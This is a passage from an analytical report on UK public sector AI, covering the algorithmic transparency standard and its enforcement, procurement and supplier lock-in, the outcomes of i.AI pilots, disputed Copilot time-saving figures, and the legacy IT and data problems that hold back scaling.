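The method, as described, also can't show whether the records change anyone's trust in government. GDS can check whether the records are clear and complete by reading them, but to learn about trust it would have to ask people, ideally comparing those who had seen a record with those who had not. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data told the Open Government Partnership that he welcomed the ATRS but it was "not sufficient in earning trust". He wanted ministers and officials to explain which problems they expected AI to solve, and to ask different communities what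 limits they would set on it.

### What happens if a body does not publish

The ATRS is government policy and has no statutory basis. Murray told MPs in his February answer that the government enforced it through spend controls, and that a team had to commit to publishing a record before receiving money for a tool the standard covers.

The controls use a framework that rates each project as low, medium or high risk, based on criteria such as cost and political priority. A digital service is high-risk if it will cost more than £50 million over its whole life, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). The government has changed the framework to also flag projects that use AI. If a flagged project is above the spending thresholds, the officials reviewing it check whether it complies with the ATRS.

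The written rule is less strict than Murray's account of it. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), teams whose projects are high-risk or subject to the closest central control must explain how they have met the commitment or plan to. But answering "no" does not automatically lead to rejection, and the team only has to explain why it cannot comply. Some flexibility is reasonable because a few tools are secret, but it lets the reviewing officials decide how strictly to apply the rule.

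The check also covers only new spending. A tool that is already running may not need new approval for years, and one like DWP's, which involved no outside supplier, might cost too little to reach the thresholds. For the projects it does cover, the check establishes only that an ATRS record exists or that someone has promised one, not that the record is accurate or that the tool works well and treats people fairly. In June 2025 HM Treasury said GDS was working on a way to check what the money had delivered, as part of its assessments of digital services. That would be a more valuable safeguard, because nobody can measure a tool's performance before it is built.

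#### The case for binding rules

In September 2026 the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, published a paper in which the Oxford legal researcher Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott described public sector AI as opaque and unaccountable. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs wrote forewords to the paper. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the group asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, to regulate public sector AI in line with human rights.

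The group said the public was "being kept in the dark" and saw little sign that developers were taking account of data protection, equality and human rights law. DWP's record partly answers both complaints, since it describes the tool in some detail and lists two completed impact assessments. But DWP published neither assessment with the record, so readers cannot judge their quality from it.

The group's claim that the rules are too weak is more convincing. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat MP, argued that individuals should not carry the burden of identifying and challenging harmful systems. The ATRS leaves much of that burden with them, because its records describe tools in general and people cannot learn from them whether a tool affected their own case. Murray had set out ministers' position in February, before the paper appeared, saying that access to DSIT's guidance, tools and expertise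 safeguarded all AI projects in government. A law could add a duty to publish and a right for people to know when a tool has influenced a decision about them, but departments would still have to identify the tools they use first.

### Buying AI

The Open Rights Group also objected to how government buys AI. It cited figures from the data company Tussell showing about 1,500 public contracts worth £3.35 billion, and warned that departments were becoming locked into a few large American suppliers. The PAC had raised a similar concern in 2025.

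In reply, DSIT mainly promised an AI procurement framework that would explain how the government would deal with a range of suppliers and use its combined buying power. The framework's latest deadline was September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has been published. DSIT had also paused its wider digital sourcing strategy. In a letter that Global Government Forum reported in May, Murray said this was because DSIT was moving its effort from writing guidance to renegotiating large technology contracts, and would reinvest the savings.

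Renegotiating a contract with one of the largest suppliers could well save more money than another document would, but it does little to help an official in a small agency who has to judge a company's claims about its AI. The Government Commercial Agency, which replaced the Crown Commercial Service in April 2026, offers a *Buyer's guidance* on AI, but readers have to give their details and join a mailing list to download it.

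The agency also runs the AI Dynamic Purchasing System. Mian had told the PAC that it had 598 suppliers, most of them small or medium-sized. Suppliers can apply to such a system at any time and then compete for individual contracts, which makes it easier for young companies to join.

#### Recommendations marked as closed

The PAC has previously doubted the government's account of its progress in this area. In June 2025 it published a separate report on the government's relationship with digital technology suppliers, and in May 2026 Catherine Little and Emran Mian told the PAC that six of the report's recommendations were closed. They cited a new Digital Suppliers Playbook and training for more than 5,000 commercial staff as evidence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026).

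Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown replied on 4 June that the committee was "not yet reassured" that some of these had been fully addressed. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), he objected that the playbook lacked practical detail on how to run a digital purchase from start to finish, that the training did not amount to a plan showing which skills departments had and lacked, and that the government had not said what proportion of its commercial staff were digital experts. He asked for answers by 2 July. His objections seem justified, because 5,000 people attending a course is weak evidence that a given department has someone who can negotiate with a large cloud company.

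The government has also delayed its biggest attempt to use its buying power, a plan to coordinate purchases of cloud computing. The plan could cover contracts worth £10 billion to £40 billion over ten years. The government now aims to complete it in April 2027 instead of December 2025.

#### Depending on a few suppliers

A department becomes locked in when its data and working methods depend so heavily on one company's product that leaving would be slow and expensive. The company can then raise its prices with little risk of losing the customer. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the public sector depended on a small number of providers, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this".

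Palantir, an American data company, worried the MPs most. UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) reports that they urged the government to use a 2027 break clause to end the company's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform, and to build a replacement or find a British one. They also wanted a strategy to end lock-in across the public sector.

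According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the government agreed in October to develop that strategy, aiming to build up its own capacity and use open standards more. The government did not commit to using the Palantir break clause, but did not rule it out. Open standards are a good place to start because they let a department move its data to a competitor's product without rebuilding everything around it.

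In April, Narayan (2026) said in *Dame Chi Onwurah Tech Sovereignty Letter Response* that a GDS team was already gathering data on how departments bought technology, including AI, and where their spending was concentrated. But he also said there were no plans for more central public reporting on whether departments complied with open standards. Unless that changes, Parliament will find it hard to tell whether the new strategy is making it easier for departments to leave their suppliers.

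## Turning pilots into working services

In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee warned that departments might each pay to learn the same lesson, because nobody was systematically gathering the results of their AI pilots and few pilots had become widely used services. A DSIT witness had told the committee that "you want to run pilots, work out what works and then scale them".

Since then, the government has expanded a few tools, closed several others and published some general lessons. It still has little reliable evidence of how much time or money AI saves, and it has made slow progress on the old systems and poor data that stop pilots from expanding.

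### The Incubator for AI

The Cabinet Office set up the Incubator for AI (i.AI) in late 2023 to build AI tools inside government instead of relying on outside suppliers. The team estimated its cost at £101 million over five years. *How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026) puts its size at about 60 people, and i.AI says it hired most of them from outside the civil service. Wani was summarising a draft playbook he wrote with four co-authors to help other governments copy the team.

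The playbook recommends choosing projects that political leaders care about, that are difficult enough to interest good engineers, and that deal with large numbers of cases. It advises teams to take on a few risky projects that could transform a service, along with smaller ones that win support in the meantime, and to put products into use and learn from what goes wrong. DSIT told the PAC that i.AI's tools followed an "open build" approach, publishing the results so that other organisations could use them.

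In January 2025 the government launched Humphrey, a set of i.AI tools named after the senior official in the sitcom *Yes, Minister*. Most of the tools described below were part of it.

| Tool | What it does | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Redbox | Summarises policy and helps civil servants prepare briefings | Closed, December 2025 |
| Parlex | Searches and analyses decades of parliamentary debates | Closed by May 2026 |
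| Caddy | Answers questions from Citizens Advice advisers | Closed by May 2026 |
| Medguard | Supports pharmacists | Closed by May 2026 |
| Consult | Analyses responses to government consultations | Development continuing, May 2026 |
| Extract | Turns old planning maps and documents into digital data | Rollout to councils "ongoing", July 2026 |

Murray explained the closures in the letter that Global Government Forum reported in May, saying the pilots had shown that AI could make offices more efficient but that more modern and widely available products had overtaken several of them. That is a good reason to close Redbox, since any general AI assistant can summarise a document. It is less convincing for Medguard and Caddy, which did specialised jobs for people outside the civil service. Murray also wanted to move the engineers to harder problems in areas such as social housing and education,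 and promised to share the findings on the AI Knowledge Hub.

Closing weak pilots is a sensible part of experimenting, and some of the work on Redbox survived. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong) describes how the business department spent two years adapting Redbox for staff who handle sensitive documents. By the time i.AI closed the original, the department had a substantially different product of its own. A department can therefore take over a central tool and keep improving it, but if every department did this, the government would be paying for many versions of the same assistant.

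Extract has come closest to national use. It was due to be available to every council in England from May 2026, but in July a government spokesperson told Civil Service World only that the rollout was continuing. Wani also mentions an i.AI application that could halve the processing time for most planning applications, from eight weeks to four. This is a forecast, and councils will need to check it against actual decision times.

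Wani argues for employing engineers directly partly because it costs less. He estimates that an i.AI engineer costs £163,000 to £178,000 a year, including pension and overheads, while a consultant from a big firm would cost £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days. The government saves money only if it has enough work to keep its own engineers busy all year. Another argument in the playbook is that permanent staff carry knowledge from one project to the next.

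### From scanning to scaling

The AI Opportunities Action Plan (the Action Plan), the government's January 2025 programme for AI in the economy and public services, asks public bodies to "scan, pilot, scale". This means looking for promising uses of AI, testing them quickly, and expanding the ones that work.

The usual way of funding government projects made it difficult to turn pilots into working services. The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) found that the process was too complex for experimental technologies and delayed decisions. Ministers responded with an approach, announced in the UK government's *Government to take a ‘test and learn’ approach with spending on AI*, that gives teams small budgets for experiments and more money once they have proof of success.

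The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars were the main test of this method. These projects, in different departments, included tools to support planning decisions, improve tax compliance, help probation officers with casework and get patients discharged from hospital. GDS and DSIT helped the teams with evaluation, safety, legal questions and plans for adoption, and brought them together to compare findings. This partly answered the PAC's request for a way to gather lessons, but it covered only the chosen projects.

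In June 2026, ten months after introducing the programme, the Government Digital Service (GDS) published *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme*. It reported that AI tools had summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, and that an NHS fund for AI diagnosis had supported millions of scans. These figures measure use rather than benefit. A probation officer might spend the saved time with offenders, or use it to correct the summary. GDS said the diagnostic tools were helping to reduce waits for results, but did not say by how much.

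GDS was more candid about the problems. Expanding the projects had been slow and had taken a lot of people and money. Teams struggled to show early evidence of value, which matters when further funding depends on it. They also had trouble with procurement rules and with data that was not ready to use. Departments had repeatedly done similar work in parallel, a problem the PAC had warned about fifteen months earlier.

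These lessons are useful but very general. GDS did not report how many of the Exemplars had expanded, stalled or closed, or what each had cost. A department considering a similar tool needs that information more than a reminder that scaling is hard. The Treasury seems to have had its own doubts about whether departments were sharing lessons effectively. In February it had set up a panel of outside advisers, including IBM, the AI company Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute, to test this, according to *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026). Outsiders may well spot problems that officials miss, though IBM and Faculty sell AI services and have an interest in the government using more of them.

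The PAC had returned to the subject in October 2025 and found adoption "uneven". According to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025), the MPs saw shortcomings in the Action Plan and in training and guidance.

#### Fewer, larger projects

GDS concluded that the government should back a smaller number of large projects and remove shared obstacles once, instead of project by project. Its examples were more AI diagnosis in the NHS and a national AI tutoring programme. i.AI and the Department for Education are developing ways to test the tutoring tools and have invited companies to help build them, with a focus on disadvantaged pupils.

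The argument about shared obstacles is sound, because ten teams should not each have to negotiate access to the same database. The preference for large projects is riskier. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed to the NHS National Programme for IT and the identity service GOV.UK Verify as earlier digital schemes that overspent or delivered too little. A failed national programme can waste years, and it costs more and affects more people than a failed pilot. The government would reduce this risk by expanding large projects in stages and publishing the results of each.

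In August 2026 Burnham's government added another route, a scheme that pays British AI companies to develop technology for public sector problems and test it in real settings (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). By December the scheme was worth £180 million. The first two contracts, announced in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), total £5.1 million, under 3% of that. The larger is for defence. The other pays Doubleword £2 million over 18 months to give government access to openly available AI models on British infrastructure and to try to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Lower running costs could help pilots grow, because a tool that is affordable for a hundred users may be too expensive to run for a hundred thousand.

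### How much time does AI save?

The government's best-known figure is an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which it reported from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. More than 20,000 civil servants used Copilot over three months for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising emails. The government said the saving was equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year.

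That comparison counts every saved minute as useful working time. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day, and 6% of 20,000 people is roughly the government's figure. But the time is saved in small pieces spread across thousands of people, so nobody gets a whole year back.

A more basic problem is that staff estimated the savings themselves, according to MLex's *UK government hails 26 minute daily saving for civil servants* (2025). People can usually tell whether a tool is convenient, but they are worse at judging how long a task would have taken without it, and they may forget the time they spent checking its output.

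The claim that Copilot saved NHS staff 43 minutes a day was even larger but had weaker support. It helped to justify a deal worth around £120 million for 505,000 staff. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* reports that a freedom of information request later traced the figure to 86 self-selected case studies, with no measurement, in a report by a firm that sells Copilot rollouts. The same document contained much lower figures, and Office Watch put the real saving at 12 minutes.

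Estimates of the time saved by the same product therefore range from 12 to 43 minutes. The savings could be real, since some people's jobs will benefit more than others, but none of these figures shows that staff completed more work or did it better. A stronger test would give the tool to a random half of a team and compare how much work each half completed and how well. The government could do this cheaply for jobs with a clear output, such as answering letters or processing applications.

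Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown made a similar objection in a March 2026 letter to Catherine Little at the Cabinet Office. In the letter, published by the House of Commons, he called the 26 minutes "curiously specific" and asked which tasks and groups of staff the figure covered. He also asked whether the benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. DSIT replied in its *Letter from Permanent Secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), dated 23 March.

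His question about costs would matter even if the time savings were measured exactly. A department saves money from the freed time only if it employs fewer people or pays for less overtime, and the public benefits only if staff use the time to do something better. Sir Geoffrey had been blunter in City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*, saying the government could not expect civil servants to become "magically more productive" just because it had bought them AI.

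### The £45 billion estimate

The government's £45 billion figure covers digital technology in general, not just AI. The *State of digital government review* (2025) put "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public sector spending. The consultancy Bain & Company delivered the review, which drew on more than 500 leaders in 120 organisations, according to The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*.

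There are good reasons for caution about this number:

- It assumes "full potential digitisation", which no large government has a realistic date for reaching.
- It combines money saved with productivity benefits, and an hour of a nurse's time does not reduce the NHS's bills unless the NHS pays for fewer hours.
- The range is wide. If £45 billion is 4% of spending, then 7% would be nearly £80 billion.

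Ministers dropped some of these qualifications when they announced it. The headline of their press release, *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, presented a mixture of savings and possible benefits as savings alone.

The science committee called the figure hype and thought this kind of messaging taught officials that over-optimism would be rewarded more than achievement and honesty. This is a serious problem for a programme that depends on pilots, because a team that expects to be rewarded for good news has little reason to report that its tool failed. The estimate is a poor basis for a budget, though it may still be useful as a rough guide to the scale of inefficiency.

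### Why old systems stop pilots from growing

A pilot can avoid problems with old technology that a working service has to deal with. A team can copy a few thousand records out of an old database, correct them by hand and test an AI tool on the result. For everyday use, the tool needs a reliable connection to the live database. An old system may not have one, and its supplier may no longer be willing to add one.

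DSIT estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024. Data is often a problem even where the software is newer, and 62% of the bodies in the NAO's survey said that access to good data was a barrier to using AI. Wani's playbook, written from inside government, describes data as potentially the largest single obstacle to scaling AI. NHS data is scattered across many systems. Most of councils' historical data is still in manual form, a problem Extract is meant to solve.

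Repairs have suffered because departments too often spent the money meant for them on other things, as DSIT told the PAC in 2025. The ringfencing and six-monthly reports that followed should make this harder, but Parliament still needs to know how many of the 21 high-risk systems that lacked funding have since received it.

The UK government has made some practical progress. It says the environment department, Defra, closed two more old data centres in early 2026. But in July, it told Civil Service World that the team working on its new approach to legacy technology was still "conducting a range of engagements and pilots".

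#### The dispute over a list

In 2026 the PAC and DSIT argued over whether the government knew enough to decide which legacy systems to tackle first. The argument came from a separate report on the cost of government services, in which the PAC asked DSIT to share its list of these systems and to identify priorities within six months.

Mian sent the list in February and asked the committee to keep it confidential, because hostile states and criminals could use it to find weak targets. The list scored systems from 1 to 6 on seven criteria, such as known security flaws, expired contracts and a shortage of people who understood them. In his letter, which the Public Accounts Committee published, he warned that the list measured how outdated a system was, not how much depended on it, and so was not a ranking of the government's riskiest systems. The data came from 2024, and DSIT had not updated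 it in 2025. The list left out the Ministry of Defence and some organisations that had not replied.

In an April letter summarised by the Public Accounts Committee, Sir Geoffrey wrote that he "would have thought" DSIT already had enough information to show where work could usefully start. He cited cyber security and the lack of capacity to support AI as reasons not to wait. Mian replied in May that the scores did not reliably show where old systems wasted the most staff time, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). DSIT would instead ask departments for their own priorities in its half-yearly reviews.

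Mian was right that an old system is not always wasteful. A forty-year-old payroll program might work well, while a newer system forces staff to type everything twice. But the committee had asked where to investigate, and an incomplete list can be good enough for that. DSIT could have asked the owners of the worst-scoring systems how many staff hours each system took up. The government had also picked out 72 high-risk systems for its 2022–25 plan, so it was evidently able to set priorities.

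The list did not cover the NHS or councils. These gaps matter for AI in particular because the government is expanding its diagnostic tools and Extract there.

DSIT's longer-term answer was to promise a Technology Modernisation Action Plan later in 2026, which was supposed to include the common measure of legacy costs that the PAC had asked for. DSIT also planned to collect data automatically, or from samples, instead of sending departments a form. GDS has moved to the culture department since DSIT made that promise, and the plan's publication is unconfirmed.

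#### Using AI to repair the old systems

In one of the most encouraging pilots, DSIT and Defra tested AI tools that help programmers repair old code in legacy systems. Mian said they completed nine months of work in four weeks, which is roughly ten times faster. The nine months is presumably an estimate of how long people would have taken without the tools, and Mian did not say how well the repaired code worked.

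The work that followed may be better evidence than the speed. Defra's staff carried on without DSIT's help and Defra launched its own programme for old applications, while DSIT extended the trial to four more public bodies. This is close to what the PAC wanted when it asked for pilots to spread. People still have to test the new code and move the data, but the tools could allow many more repairs with the existing money.

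### Sharing data

Officials can also be reluctant to share data that their systems could supply. The think tank Reform told the PAC that government was too risk-averse about sharing data, and DSIT agreed that the culture had to change. Other witnesses warned that people worry about companies using sensitive public data to develop AI. Both concerns are reasonable, and they call for different rules, one set for sharing data between public bodies, such as letting a council check a resident's benefits record, and another for giving copies of that data to technology companies.

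The government's main project, the National Data Library, is meant to make public sector data easier to find and reuse. Labour promised it in its 2024 manifesto, and DSIT announced more than £100 million for it. In May 2026 Murray said the priority was now to build its "technical plumbing" through a rule on application programming interfaces (APIs), standard ways for one computer system to request data from another. If departments follow the rule, an AI tool could get current records directly instead of relying on copies. This would remove one of the main differences between a pilot and a working service.

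The Roadmap promised early projects that would show new uses of public data, but Civil Service World's progress check in July reported none finished. DSIT had also shifted effort from its guidance on data and AI ethics, which remains available online, to technical infrastructure. That may speed up the technical work, but the Local Government Association had told the PAC that few people trust the government with their personal data, and better connections between databases alone will not change that.
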